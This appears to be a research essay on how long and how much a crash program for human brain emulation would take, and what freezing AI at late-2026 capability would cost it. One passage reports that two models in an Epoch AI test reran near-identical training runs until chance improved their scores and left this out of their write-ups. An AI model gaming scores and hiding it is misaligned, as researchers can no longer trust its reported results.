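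The number needed is unknown, but it depends on how many combinations of conditions matter. Suppose there are 500 types of neuron, and researchers test each with 20 patterns of input, in 10 chemical environments, at 10 points in time. That makes 1 million measurements:

500 × 20 × 10 × 10 = 1 million

With 5,000 types and 100 chemical environments, the total is 100 million measurements. Repeating each measurement to average out noise would multiply either total, while software that chose the most informative experiments might reduce it.

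The cells take one to three months to develop working synapses, and more money can't shorten that. The laboratory could grow millions of dishes at once, but if each round of experiments depended on the results of the last, it could run only 4 to 12 rounds a year. Neurons in a dish are also young, and they lack the normal inputs, hormones and sleep of a brain. Researchers would therefore need to check the rules learned from them in living animals, by training an animal, scanning it, and seeing whether its emulation goes on learning as its littermates do.

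Researchers could also simulate the molecules in a synapse instead of growing cells in a dish. A simulation can show every intermediate step, not just the end point. But with current software, simulating even one small part of a neuron for long enough to capture learning would probably cost at least $20,000, hundreds of times as much as growing and examining a real cell.

### Whether understanding the parts is enough

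These estimates reflect a disagreement about what emulation requires us to know. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a parts list and local rules would be enough. Dalrymple argues that the list is fairly short, while Byrnes doubts that anyone could complete it without working out what each part of the brain does.

Dalrymple argues that an emulation can ignore most of what is inside a cell, including how it switches its genes on and off. People can perceive and respond within a fraction of a second, so individual neurons must work faster still. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals that fast, except across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other fast signals must be electrical. Electrical signals depend on voltage differences, which in tissue exist only across membranes. The processing behind thought must therefore take place in membranes and synapses.

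The argument is strong for a thought that lasts a second. Commenters on the dialogue objected that the thinking people care about takes minutes or longer, which leaves time for slower chemistry. One suggested the test case of a mathematics olympiad champion scanned just before an exam. An emulation with fixed synapses might still solve the problems using skills the champion already had, but it could never have learned those skills itself. Dalrymple replied that this limitation would probably apply to uploads made by any method he knew of.

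Byrnes also wants a human connectome, but he expects researchers to then work out what each circuit is for and how it does it. His main example is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that makes a nursing mother release milk. While her young suckle, the neurons fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. It took researchers decades to build a model in which realistic neurons produced these pulses, even though they could reach the cells unusually easily and knew exactly what they wanted to reproduce. In the model, published in 2008, the neurons release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. A programmer who knew what the circuit was for could instead have simply written a rule that releases a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

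He also questions whether the list of parts would be short. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some synapses join three neurons instead of the two shown in textbooks, and one of the three sends its signal backward, out of a dendrite. Byrnes suspects there are many such oddities. If so, cataloging them could take as much work as understanding the brain's circuits. He thinks there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuits, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to specify them and everything else in the body.

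The milk example supports both sides. A model built from parts did eventually work, and building it didn't require a theory of maternal behavior. But the researchers could tell it worked only because they knew what the neurons were supposed to do. An emulation of the whole brain would contain thousands of circuits whose purpose is unknown, and an error in one of them might cause only general symptoms that don't identify the faulty circuit. Fixing such an error would require some reverse engineering, even if the program had planned to avoid it.

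The two positions also apply to different kinds of emulation. Several of Byrnes's examples take minutes or hours, so Dalrymple's argument about speed does not cover them. A program could ignore most of them if it needed to produce only a few seconds of plausible activity, but not if it needed to produce an emulation that could work as a scientist.

Dalrymple suggests testing the approach on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. They can be thin enough for researchers to watch every neuron fire, then scan the same clump and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the activity. Because organoids are cheap and quick to scan, a team could repeat the cycle many times and find out which labels and equations it had missed. Sandberg proposed a test without tissue, in which researchers would take an artificial network that performs a known computation, disguise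 it as a brain scan, and see whether the software could recover the computation. This would expose faults in the software, but it wouldn't show which biological details were missing.

Passing the organoid test would still leave much unproven. Lisa Thiergart pointed out that some processes may exist only in a whole brain, and that a small sample may not behave normally without the inputs those processes provide. Organoids also have no behavior, so researchers could only compare patterns of firing, and nobody knows how close the match must be for the remaining differences not to matter. With a trained worm or fish, they could check whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned.

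## What freezing AI at today's level takes away

Today's AI could already write much of the software that an emulation program needs. It is much worse at deciding which experiment to run next, and a freeze would stop it from improving. The freeze might delay a human emulation by about 3 to 28 years, depending on when AGI would otherwise arrive. If the freeze also covered specialized tools, it could add tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to the cost of proofreading.

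### Three versions of the freeze

The narrowest version of the freeze stops only general-purpose frontier models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, to help coordinate a slowdown (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*). A rule based on perplexity would presumably not affect neuron-tracing software, because it works on images.

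A broader freeze would also stop progress in specialized tools. Its wording would matter a great deal, because the program has to train its own neural networks for tracing and for predicting function from structure. A ban on all training would rule out the most promising way to set the emulation's parameters. The estimates below assume that methods stay as they are in December 2026 but the program can retrain the networks on its own data.

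The third version also slows progress in chips. That could happen even without a rule about chips, because sales to AI companies fund much of the development of the fastest ones.

All the costs in the table are calculated.

| | Only frontier models stop | Specialized tools stop too | Chip progress also slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | $7.5 billion to $70 billion | $84 billion to $1.9 trillion | The same |
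| Modeling | New prediction methods | Today's methods, retrained | Today's methods, with less computing per dollar |
| Segmentation in 2036 | $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion | The same | $7.4 billion to $15 billion |
| Running one emulation in 2036 | $5 million to $22 million a year | The same | $31 million to $124 million a year |

The first proofreading figure assumes one more improvement as large as PATHFINDER's, which was 27- to 84-fold. The second figure's lower end assumes that the savings from today's other proofreading programs multiply in full, and its upper end assumes that they add nothing.

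For computing, the formula is

cost in t years = cost today × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the number of years it takes for prices to halve. Schons's assumption that Moore's law closes a 1,000-fold gap in 20 years implies that h is 2. The last column assumes that h is 4. If prices stopped falling altogether, segmentation would still cost $42 billion to $84 billion in 2036.

A freeze might make computing cheaper at first. AI companies would no longer need the chips they now use to train frontier models, and segmentation would take at most 2.5 percent of the world's supply.

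The first two versions differ mainly in the cost of proofreading. Under the narrow version, the program could also use today's coding agents to build better tracing software. The agents could check each new design against the hundreds of thousands of decisions that expert proofreaders have already made. This suits current AI, which performs best on tasks with checkable answers.

### What AI can do in December 2026

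METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers could be checked, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Three more years at that pace would be ten doublings, to about 27,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. A freeze would give up however much of that growth would otherwise have happened.

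Everyday work is harder for AI than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an eight-hour task on the test scale corresponds to about 15 minutes of real work.

Newer models still save researchers a lot of time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two AI models chosen at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The program would keep Fable 5 and its successors up to December 2026 but get no further gains of this kind.

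Current AI systems are weakest at research judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas models a year ago were clearly below it. A freeze that began a year later might therefore leave the program with a much better research assistant.

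*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent a method, not just carry one out. Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to find a new way of training language models, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

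Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training did better but still fell short of it, so the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

This habit would be dangerous in an emulation program. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg worries that modelers will get stuck adjusting parameters, because a bad model of something as flexible as a brain can still fit the data very well. An AI system that looks for good scores would make this more likely. Mistakes would also cost more money than they do in AI research. At $2 per GPU-hour, each model in Epoch's test used about $6,000 of computing, while recording and mapping a cubic millimeter of brain might cost $500,000 to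 $5 million even with better methods.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar split between engineering and judgment in two case studies. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more positive account of its own researchers' work. By its measurements, the company now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and a freeze starting now would presumably prevent that.

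### Dalrymple's ranking of what AI could take over

In the 2023 dialogue, Dalrymple ranked five parts of the program from easiest to hardest to automate. The first column below is his ranking, and the other two apply the 2026 evidence to it.

| Part of the program | Within reach of today's AI | Still mostly human work |
|---|---|---|
| Turning images into a connectome | Segmentation and most corrections | Difficult merges, and checks on unfamiliar tissue |
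| Modeling how the mapped neurons behave | Writing simulations and fitting parameters | Working out which biology is missing |
| Smarter microscopy | Writing and testing control software | Confirming that faster scans lose nothing important |
| Engineering microscopes and tissue-handling machines | Design calculations, drawings and control software | Building prototypes and making them reliable |
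| Planning manufacturing, repairs and replacements | Schedules, orders and diagnosis of simple faults | Most repairs, and decisions when a supplier or design fails |

A smarter microscope could scan a block quickly, then spend extra time during the scan only where software can't tell two fibers apart. If this halved the average imaging time, it would save $18 billion of the $36 billion that microscopes would cost at LICONN's measured speed. Engineers could test much of the idea by deleting data from existing images and measuring how much worse the tracing gets, so today's coding agents could do a large share of the work.

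Dalrymple ranked modeling as the second-easiest part because he saw it as a mathematical problem. That now looks too optimistic, because current AI can handle much of the mathematics but can't supply measurements that nobody has made. He ranked manufacturing hardest because running it without people would require something close to a superintelligence to maintain a fleet of robots. A crash program doesn't need that, since it can hire people to do repairs.

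His ranking also leaves out the choice of what to investigate. In Sandberg's account, when an emulation disagrees with the animal, the team first checks the simulation for mistakes, then the scan, then the recordings. If all three seem correct, it has to ask whether it is missing part of the biology. AI assistants could run the first three checks in parallel, but Sandberg expected the last question to need a deep understanding of the field. The main limits on speed identified by the end of the dialogue are building things, running experiments and working out what is missing.

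### Robots in the laboratory

There is much less evidence about AI in wet laboratories than about AI that writes software. Google DeepMind's latest robot-control model, introduced in November, turns images and instructions into movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). Its developers tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including pipetting liquids (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). In a proof-of-concept pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot using the model sorted metal brackets with 96 percent success after a few weeks of extra training, but Google did not publish the number of trials.

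A 96 percent success rate would be far too low for brain tissue that cannot be replaced. Suppose each of 1.2 million blocks goes through ten handling steps, and every failure ruins the block:

0.96¹⁰ = 0.66

About 400,000 blocks would be lost, or a third of the brain. To save 99.9 percent of all the blocks, each step would have to succeed 99.99 percent of the time. Real losses would be lower, because a robot that fails to pick something up can usually try again. But swollen gel tears more easily than a steel bracket, and nobody has published a success rate for robots handling the gel.

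The program could use ordinary laboratory machines for much of the work, since they repeat a fixed sequence of movements and need no advances in AI. Sandberg thinks tissue handling has to be automated from the start. Robots that could also deal with exceptions would save the most if the microscopes were slow. The dialogue mentions 100,000 technicians for Dalrymple's 600,000 microscopes, or one for every six. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost $15 billion a year, and over ten years their wages would exceed the $120 billion price of the microscopes. The same ratio gives very different bills for smaller fleets:

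| Imaging speed | Microscopes for a five-year scan | Technicians | Wages over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICONN, measured | 180,000 | 30,000 | $22.5 billion |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed | 3,200 | 530 | $400 million |

A freeze on robotics would hardly affect the budget for running the faster microscopes. It might matter more during development, when the experiments keep changing and a fixed machine is less useful.

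### How much faster AGI would be

The 2026 memo's steps for building an emulation after AGI add up to 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, six months might be possible if almost everything worked the first time and the builders spent about $10 billion on equipment. A more cautious team might test the method on monkeys first, which would take longer.

Most of this time goes to physical work that even a superintelligence could not skip. Neurons in a dish need months to mature, and tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment. According to the memo, a superintelligence is also unlikely to find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, because the information is spread through the whole organ in details about 15 nanometers across. A program with frozen AI would need much the same microscopes, so the freeze would add little to the scan itself.

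The delay caused by a freeze also depends on how long AGI would have taken to arrive:

years lost = length of the frozen program − (years until AGI + years of work after AGI)

The table uses the memo's 7 to 20 months for the work after AGI. It compares a 15-year program, the length of Dalrymple's plan, with a 30-year one. All figures except the arrival dates are calculated.

| AGI without a freeze | Emulation without a freeze | Years lost if the frozen program takes 15 | Years lost if it takes 30 |
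|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | In 2–3 years | 12–13 | 27–28 |
| In 5 years | In 6–7 years | 8–9 | 23–24 |
| In 10 years | In 11–12 years | 3–4 | 18–19 |

The first date is OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, which might be less capable than the memo's AGI. The other two are the ends of the memo's most likely range.

The comparison also assumes that the AGI is safe and that its owners would use it to build an emulation. Soares and Yudkowsky want a halt because they don't expect AGI to be safe, so they would not count these years as lost.

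### Physical work or research judgment

One view is that a freeze costs little, because experiments set the pace and AI can't make cells grow faster. If physical work takes up a share p of the research time, and AI makes everything else k times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/k)

AI research gives a useful upper bound for k today because it involves no tissue. METR concluded that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

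If physical work takes up half the time in emulation research and today's AI doubles the speed of the rest, the research goes 1.33 times as fast overall. Research that would take 15 years without AI would take about 11. An AI that did all the non-physical work instantly would cut the total to 7.5 years, so on these assumptions the freeze adds less than four years.

But the formula assumes that better AI would run the same experiments. A better researcher might need far fewer of them. Work on plasticity in lab-grown neurons can go through only 4 to 12 rounds a year if each round depends on the last, so the number of rounds largely determines how long it takes:

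| Rounds needed | At 12 a year | At 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 1 year |
| 40 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 8.3 years | 25 years |

The memo allows 3 to 12 months for learning how neurons behave, enough time for at most 12 rounds of experiments. This in effect assumes that AGI would choose its experiments so well that a few rounds would be enough. If people helped by today's AI needed 100 rounds, the freeze could add decades, even if each round took no longer than before.

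The second view therefore fits the published estimates better. Even if the memo is too optimistic by a factor of three, the physical work takes less than two to five years, so most of a 15-year program must be spent on something else. Much of that time goes to finding out what to measure and why a model fails, which is what current AI does worst. According to the memo, working out the neurons' rules requires capabilities close to AGI.

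That last claim is probably too strong. A crash program could still hire many more researchers than the few hundred who work on emulation today. It could also run many different experiments in each round, so that a poor choice wasted some dishes but not three months. A well-funded attempt on the worm would be a cheap way to find out how much these measures can make up for the freeze. If a large team using today's AI still needed decades, the freeze would probably be a severe setback for emulating a human brain.

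## How fast and how costly past megaprojects were

Apollo met its deadline, and the Human Genome Project finished more than two years early. The James Webb telescope cost nearly twice its 2009 budget, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is about 18 years behind its original schedule. Much of the difference comes from whether a project could scale up a working method or had to wait for one. A brain emulation program would have to scale up some methods that already work and wait for others.

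The table gives costs in 2025 dollars. The conversions are calculated and approximate.

| Project | Planned cost | Actual cost | Planned years | Actual years | Peak workforce | Peak share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | $33 billion | 1942–44 | 1942–46 | About 130,000 | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $240 billion | $309 billion | 1961–69 | 1961–69 | About 410,000 | 0.4% |
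| Human Genome Project (US share) | $7.1 billion | $6.4 billion | 1990–2005 | 1990–2003 | Thousands | 0.004% |
| Large Hadron Collider (materials) | $4.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 1996–2005 | 1996–2009 | Over 12,000 at CERN | International |
| James Webb telescope | $7 billion | $13 billion | 2009–14 | 2009–21 | Over 10,000 in total | Under 0.01% |
| ITER | $10 billion | Over $25 billion (forecast) | 2006–16 | 2006–34 (forecast) | No figure | International |
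| Operation Warp Speed | $12 billion | $22 billion | May 2020–January 2021 | May 2020–spring 2021 | No figure | 0.08% |

Apollo's duration here ends at the first Moon landing, though the program continued until 1973. The James Webb Space Telescope's duration is measured from NASA's 2009 budget to launch, but NASA had been working on the telescope since the 1990s, when it hoped to launch in 2007 at a much lower cost. Operation Warp Speed, the US program for COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. It missed that target by several months, but the first vaccine was in use seven months after the program began.

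The atomic bomb project had by far the largest overrun. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, gives a first estimate of $148 million and a final cost of $2.2 billion, 15 times as much, in the dollars of the time. Part of the money paid for separate uranium and plutonium plants, which the army built because nobody knew which nuclear fuel would be easier to produce. The project continued despite the overrun because congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding.

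Stine's total for Apollo comes to about $150 billion in today's dollars, half of the $309 billion in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The higher figure includes buildings, salaries and overhead, and it adjusts for inflation with an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than prices in general. Costs could also rise faster than general prices for a brain emulation program that buys tens of thousands of specialized microscopes.

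NASA came fairly close to its Apollo budget because its administrator, James Webb, had padded it. According to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which draws on a biography of Webb, the first projection was $10 billion, but Webb objected that this assumed everything would work every time. His staff raised it to $13 billion, and he told Congress it would be more than $20 billion. The final cost of $25.8 billion was 29 percent above Webb's $20 billion figure and 158 percent above the first projection.

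### Scaling up a method or waiting for a discovery

When President Kennedy proposed a moon landing in 1961, rockets had already put people into space. NASA needed much larger rockets and many new machines, but no new physics. Money could therefore speed up the work, and Congress provided it early. Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years, to a peak of about $42 billion a year in today's dollars (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). The peak came in 1966, three years before the landing.

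NASA also paid to settle the main scientific unknown in advance. Some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the moon's surface, so the agency launched 21 robotic missions in seven years. They cost about $12 billion in today's dollars, or 4 percent of what Apollo cost. Meeting Schons's three preconditions for starting on a human brain would cost at most $250 million, or 0.25 percent of a $100 billion program, so the program could spend much more on answering such questions first.

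ITER started from a weaker position, because when its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006, no fusion reactor had ever produced more energy than it took to heat the fuel. ITER is supposed to produce ten times the heating energy. Its delays so far have come mostly from manufacturing faults, design changes and the difficulty of dividing the work among dozens of countries, so they are not direct evidence that the physics is wrong. But the members won't know whether the reactor meets its goal until they have paid for nearly all of it.

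The Manhattan Project lies in between. Physicists had split uranium atoms in 1938, but they didn't achieve a controlled chain reaction until December 1942, the month Roosevelt gave final approval to build the bomb. The project still succeeded, but it cost 15 times the estimate.

The parts of an emulation program fall along the same range:

| Part of the program | Closest precedent | Why |
|---|---|---|
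| Storage and computers | Large Hadron Collider | CERN already handles exabytes of data |
| Electron microscopy | Apollo | Teams have imaged a cubic millimeter and mainly need more and faster machines |
| Cheap imaging of expanded tissue | Genome project in 1990 | The method works on tiny samples but is too slow |
| Tracing and proofreading | Genome project in the mid-1990s | Software does most of the work but still makes too many errors |
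| Predicting how neurons behave | ITER | Nobody has done it for a whole brain, even a worm's |
| Rules of plasticity | ITER | Nobody knows how many measurements they require |

Clear goals also matter. Stine compares the Manhattan Project and Apollo with US research on energy technology, which cost more than either, $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, but which most observers consider less successful. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one concrete goal and one customer, the government. Energy research had to diversify supplies, protect the environment and produce something companies could sell. An emulation program that hadn't decided whether to build a generic brain or copy a particular person could spend years on measurements its final product didn't need.

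Under Operation Warp Speed, the US government paid companies to make vaccines before trials had shown which ones worked, accepting that it might have to throw some away. An emulation program could handle uncertainty in a similar way by building several types of microscope at once. But vaccine developers already had years of research on related coronaviruses and knew what a successful trial would look like.

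### How the genome project finished early

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA. It is the closest precedent for mapping a human connectome, since both require machines to repeat a small biological measurement an enormous number of times. When a group first discussed the idea seriously in 1985, many biologists thought it was crazy or premature, according to *The Human Genome Project* by Morgan, Patrinos and Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health's part of the project from 1993. In 1988 a National Research Council committee recommended spending about $200 million a year for 15 years.

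US funding for the Human Genome Project grew slowly. It was $87 million in 1990 and didn't pass $200 million a year until 1995, according to Department of Energy figures. By February 1999, nine years into the project, the laboratories had sequenced less than 15 percent of the genome, which was far behind if judged by output alone.

They then finished a draft of 90 percent of the genome in about 15 months. This required a tenfold increase in output within a few months, although earlier attempts to do more than double or triple it in a year had nearly always failed. By January 2000 the 20 sequencing centers were together reading 1,000 bases a second. In the mid-1980s, the best-equipped laboratories had read about 1,000 a day, so the average center was now about 4,300 times as fast:

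1,000 per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 20 centers = 4.3 million bases per center per day

Funding explains little of this acceleration, since the US budget grew by only 19 percent between 1998 and 2000. Francis Collins and colleagues credit years of earlier work on automation, software and chemistry, which had removed successive bottlenecks. New sequencing machines also helped, though they came straight off the production line in 1999 and worked poorly for the first few months.

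In May 1998 a new company, Celera Genomics, announced that it would sequence the genome in competition with the public project. The instrument maker Perkin-Elmer put up $300 million or more for the venture, according to *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002). Perkin-Elmer also owned the company that made the sequencing machines in almost all genome laboratories, so it could profit from both sides of the race. Celera did its sequencing in nine months with 300 of the new machines (Weitzman, 2001, *The Celera paper*) and combined the results with the public project's data.

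Scientists disagree about how much the competition helped. In *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, Russo reports that Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest public centers, credited the speedup to Celera and the new machines. But Waterston and other center directors had been calling for a faster pace since the mid-1990s. The geneticist Philip Green argued that competition encourages shortcuts that may harm the final result, The Scientist reported. An emulation program could create some of the same pressure by paying two teams to image the same kind of tissue with different methods. Having them race to scan a human donor would be riskier, because neither team could repeat a rushed scan.

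### What a genome cost

Sequencing cost roughly $10 per base in 1990. The project aimed to bring this below $0.25 and had reached less than $0.09 by November 2002, according to *Human Genome Project Goals* from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The cost fell more than 100-fold in 12 years. The table shows what a whole genome cost at different times, not adjusted for inflation.

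| Genome | Cost |
|---|---|
| First human genome, finished in 2003 | $500 million to $1 billion |
| A second one in 2003 (hypothetical) | About $50 million |
| High-quality draft, 2006 | About $14 million |
| High-quality draft, late 2015 | Under $1,500 |

The 2015 price is for a draft that relies on the first genome as a guide, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even so, most of the fall came after the project ended, when companies introduced entirely new sequencing methods. A government that had waited until 2015 could have sequenced a genome for almost nothing, but with no reference genome to guide the work. A crash program for brain emulation would pay a similar premium for being first.

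Most of the Human Genome Project's US budget went on things other than sequencing the human genome. NHGRI estimates that the draft cost about $300 million and finishing the sequence another $150 million, including work in other countries. The whole US program cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The rest paid for developing technology, making preliminary maps, sequencing other species, studying ethics and managing the project. If mapping a brain followed the same pattern, animal work and developing methods could cost more than scanning the donor.

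But repeating the genome project's success would not be enough. At the price MICrONS paid per cubic millimeter, a map of a human brain would cost $120 trillion. If that price fell 100-fold, a mostly uncorrected map would still cost $1.2 trillion. The jump in scale is also larger than the genome project's. In 1990 the longest genome anyone had sequenced was a virus's, with about 230,000 bases, and the human genome is 13,000 times as long. A human brain is 1.2 million times the size of the largest piece of mammalian brain anyone has mapped.

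### What "finished" meant in 2003 and 2022

The genome project met its deadline partly because its leaders chose an achievable standard for "finished". NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives that standard as fewer than one error per 10,000 bases, with no gaps except where existing technology couldn't read the DNA. The number of gaps fell from more than 150,000 in the 2000 draft to fewer than 400, but those that remained made up 8 percent of the genome.

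Filling the gaps took another 19 years. The missing DNA was highly repetitive, and machines that read it in short pieces couldn't tell where each piece belonged. Two new methods solved this by reading much longer stretches, one of them up to a million bases at a time, according to NHGRI's *Researchers generate the first complete, gapless sequence of a human genome*. The new sequence added nearly 200 million bases, as Nurk, Koren and colleagues report in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, but it still left out the Y chromosome.

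A human connectome might well go the same way, with most of the brain mapped on schedule and the hardest parts left until better instruments exist. The 2003 genome was still very useful because the missing regions contained few genes, but gaps might do more harm to an emulation. If the hardest 8 percent of neurons to trace were the ones with the longest axons, the model would lose many of the connections between distant brain regions.

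Geneticists could also combine DNA from several donors. About 70 percent of the original sequence came from one person and the rest from 19 others, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. If a section of one donor's DNA was damaged or hard to read, they could use another donor's. Neurons don't match one-to-one between people, so a brain emulation project couldn't repair a torn slice of one brain with a slice of another.

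Quality control is easier to copy. The sequencing centers checked random samples of each other's files, and the project's managers tracked output weekly and could reassign work if a center fell behind. They could do this because everyone agreed on what a correct base was, but there is no such agreement on how accurate a connectome must be, let alone how closely a digital neuron must resemble a real one.

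### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

The two best-known attempts to simulate a mammal's brain fell far short of what their leader promised. Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build a detailed digital model of a rodent brain. In a 2009 talk he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of its flagship research programs, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

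In July 2014, less than a year after the project began, more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter of protest to the European Commission, and hundreds more later signed it. They objected to the project's narrow focus, its management and a plan that dropped most research on cognition from its core. Many of their colleagues also thought a large-scale simulation was premature when so little was known about the brain's wiring. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership and shifted toward building tools for other researchers.

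The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, and an online platform for sharing data and models, but it did not simulate a human brain. Blue Brain published a model of 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2015 and later one with 4.2 million. Schons describes the larger model as less than 10 percent of a rat's brain, but it is only about 2 percent if, as he estimates, rats have three times as many neurons as mice.

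Schons disputes the common view that Blue Brain simply failed. He credits it with advancing the field's tools and data, but concedes that some of its early aims proved harder than its planners expected. He also points out that there was no computer model of even a worm when Blue Brain began, whereas researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of flies.

That reasonably defends the research, but it doesn't justify the forecast. Markram's teams had no mammalian connectome, so they used statistical rules to guess which neurons connected. A crash program would avoid that problem by measuring the wiring first, but it would still have to work out how the mapped neurons behave. Blue Brain's experience suggests that a large, expensive simulation does little to answer that question without measurements of that behavior. Governments that had funded a "human brain in ten years" and received an atlas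 might not fund a second attempt, so a crash program should promise a fly or mouse emulation first.

### How much a $100 billion budget might overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent finished both on time and within budget, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. The average overrun varies greatly by type of project. The last column applies it to a $100 billion budget:

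final cost = $100 billion × (1 + overrun)

| Type of project | Average overrun | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | $101 billion |
| Aerospace | 60% | $160 billion |
| Information technology | 73% | $173 billion |
| Nuclear power | 120% | $220 billion |

Aerospace is probably the best guide for a program that has to develop and build specialized instruments, so $160 billion is a reasonable central estimate. But a minority of projects overrun by far more than the average. About 18 percent of information technology projects overran by more than half, and the average overrun in that group was 447 percent. At that rate, a program budgeted at $100 billion would cost $547 billion.

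Flyvbjerg and Gardner argue that solar farms stay on budget because builders install the same panel thousands of times and get better at it. Nuclear plants are closer to one-off designs, and they produce no power until they are complete. Much of the imaging would be like a solar farm, with thousands of identical microscopes working through 1.2 million similar blocks of tissue. Working out how neurons behave can't be divided into identical units, so most of the overrun would probably come from that work.

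These statistics may still understate the likely overrun for brain emulation. They compare the final cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build, when engineers have usually drawn up detailed plans. The $100 billion figure for a human brain is a much rougher estimate. Such comparisons can also leave out canceled projects. Francis Collins and colleagues give the Superconducting Super Collider's projected cost as $11 billion and its projected completion date as 1999. Congress canceled it in 1993, after spending about $2 billion.

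### Whether governments could afford it

A $100 billion program spread over ten years would cost $10 billion a year, about 0.03 percent of US economic output. If it overran its budget as much as aerospace projects do, it would average $16 billion a year. Apollo's spending peaked at about 1.9 times its yearly average. With a similar pattern, this program's spending would peak at $30 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of output. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took four times that share at their peaks.

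Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculate that the Manhattan Project's peak share would now be worth about $122 billion a year. A government willing to spend that much could pay for the $160 billion program in 16 months, if there were a way to spend the money that fast. It could pay for Dalrymple's $500 billion plan in about four years. (Berg and Ho also give a higher figure of $244 billion a year, based on 0.8 percent of output, but that was NASA's entire budget, not only Apollo.)

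Companies already invest more than $100 billion a year in AI. Berg and Ho projected that AI hardware in the United States would cost an average of about $230 billion a year through 2027, so $100 billion would cover about five months. Spending at that rate shows that the economy can supply equipment on this scale. Governments couldn't simply redirect the money under an AI freeze, though, because investors put it up in the hope of a profit.

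People would be scarcer than money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so $10 billion a year would come to more than $20 million a year per person. If the program recruited all 5,000 people in the wider field, it would still have $2 million a year for each. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years, less than a tenth of the program's $100 billion budget.

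Apollo began with a much larger base. NASA already had about 10,000 civil servants in 1960 and nearly 35,000 by 1964. Companies did most of the work and employed 376,700 people on it in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Many of them came from an aircraft and missile industry that already had experience building similar machines.

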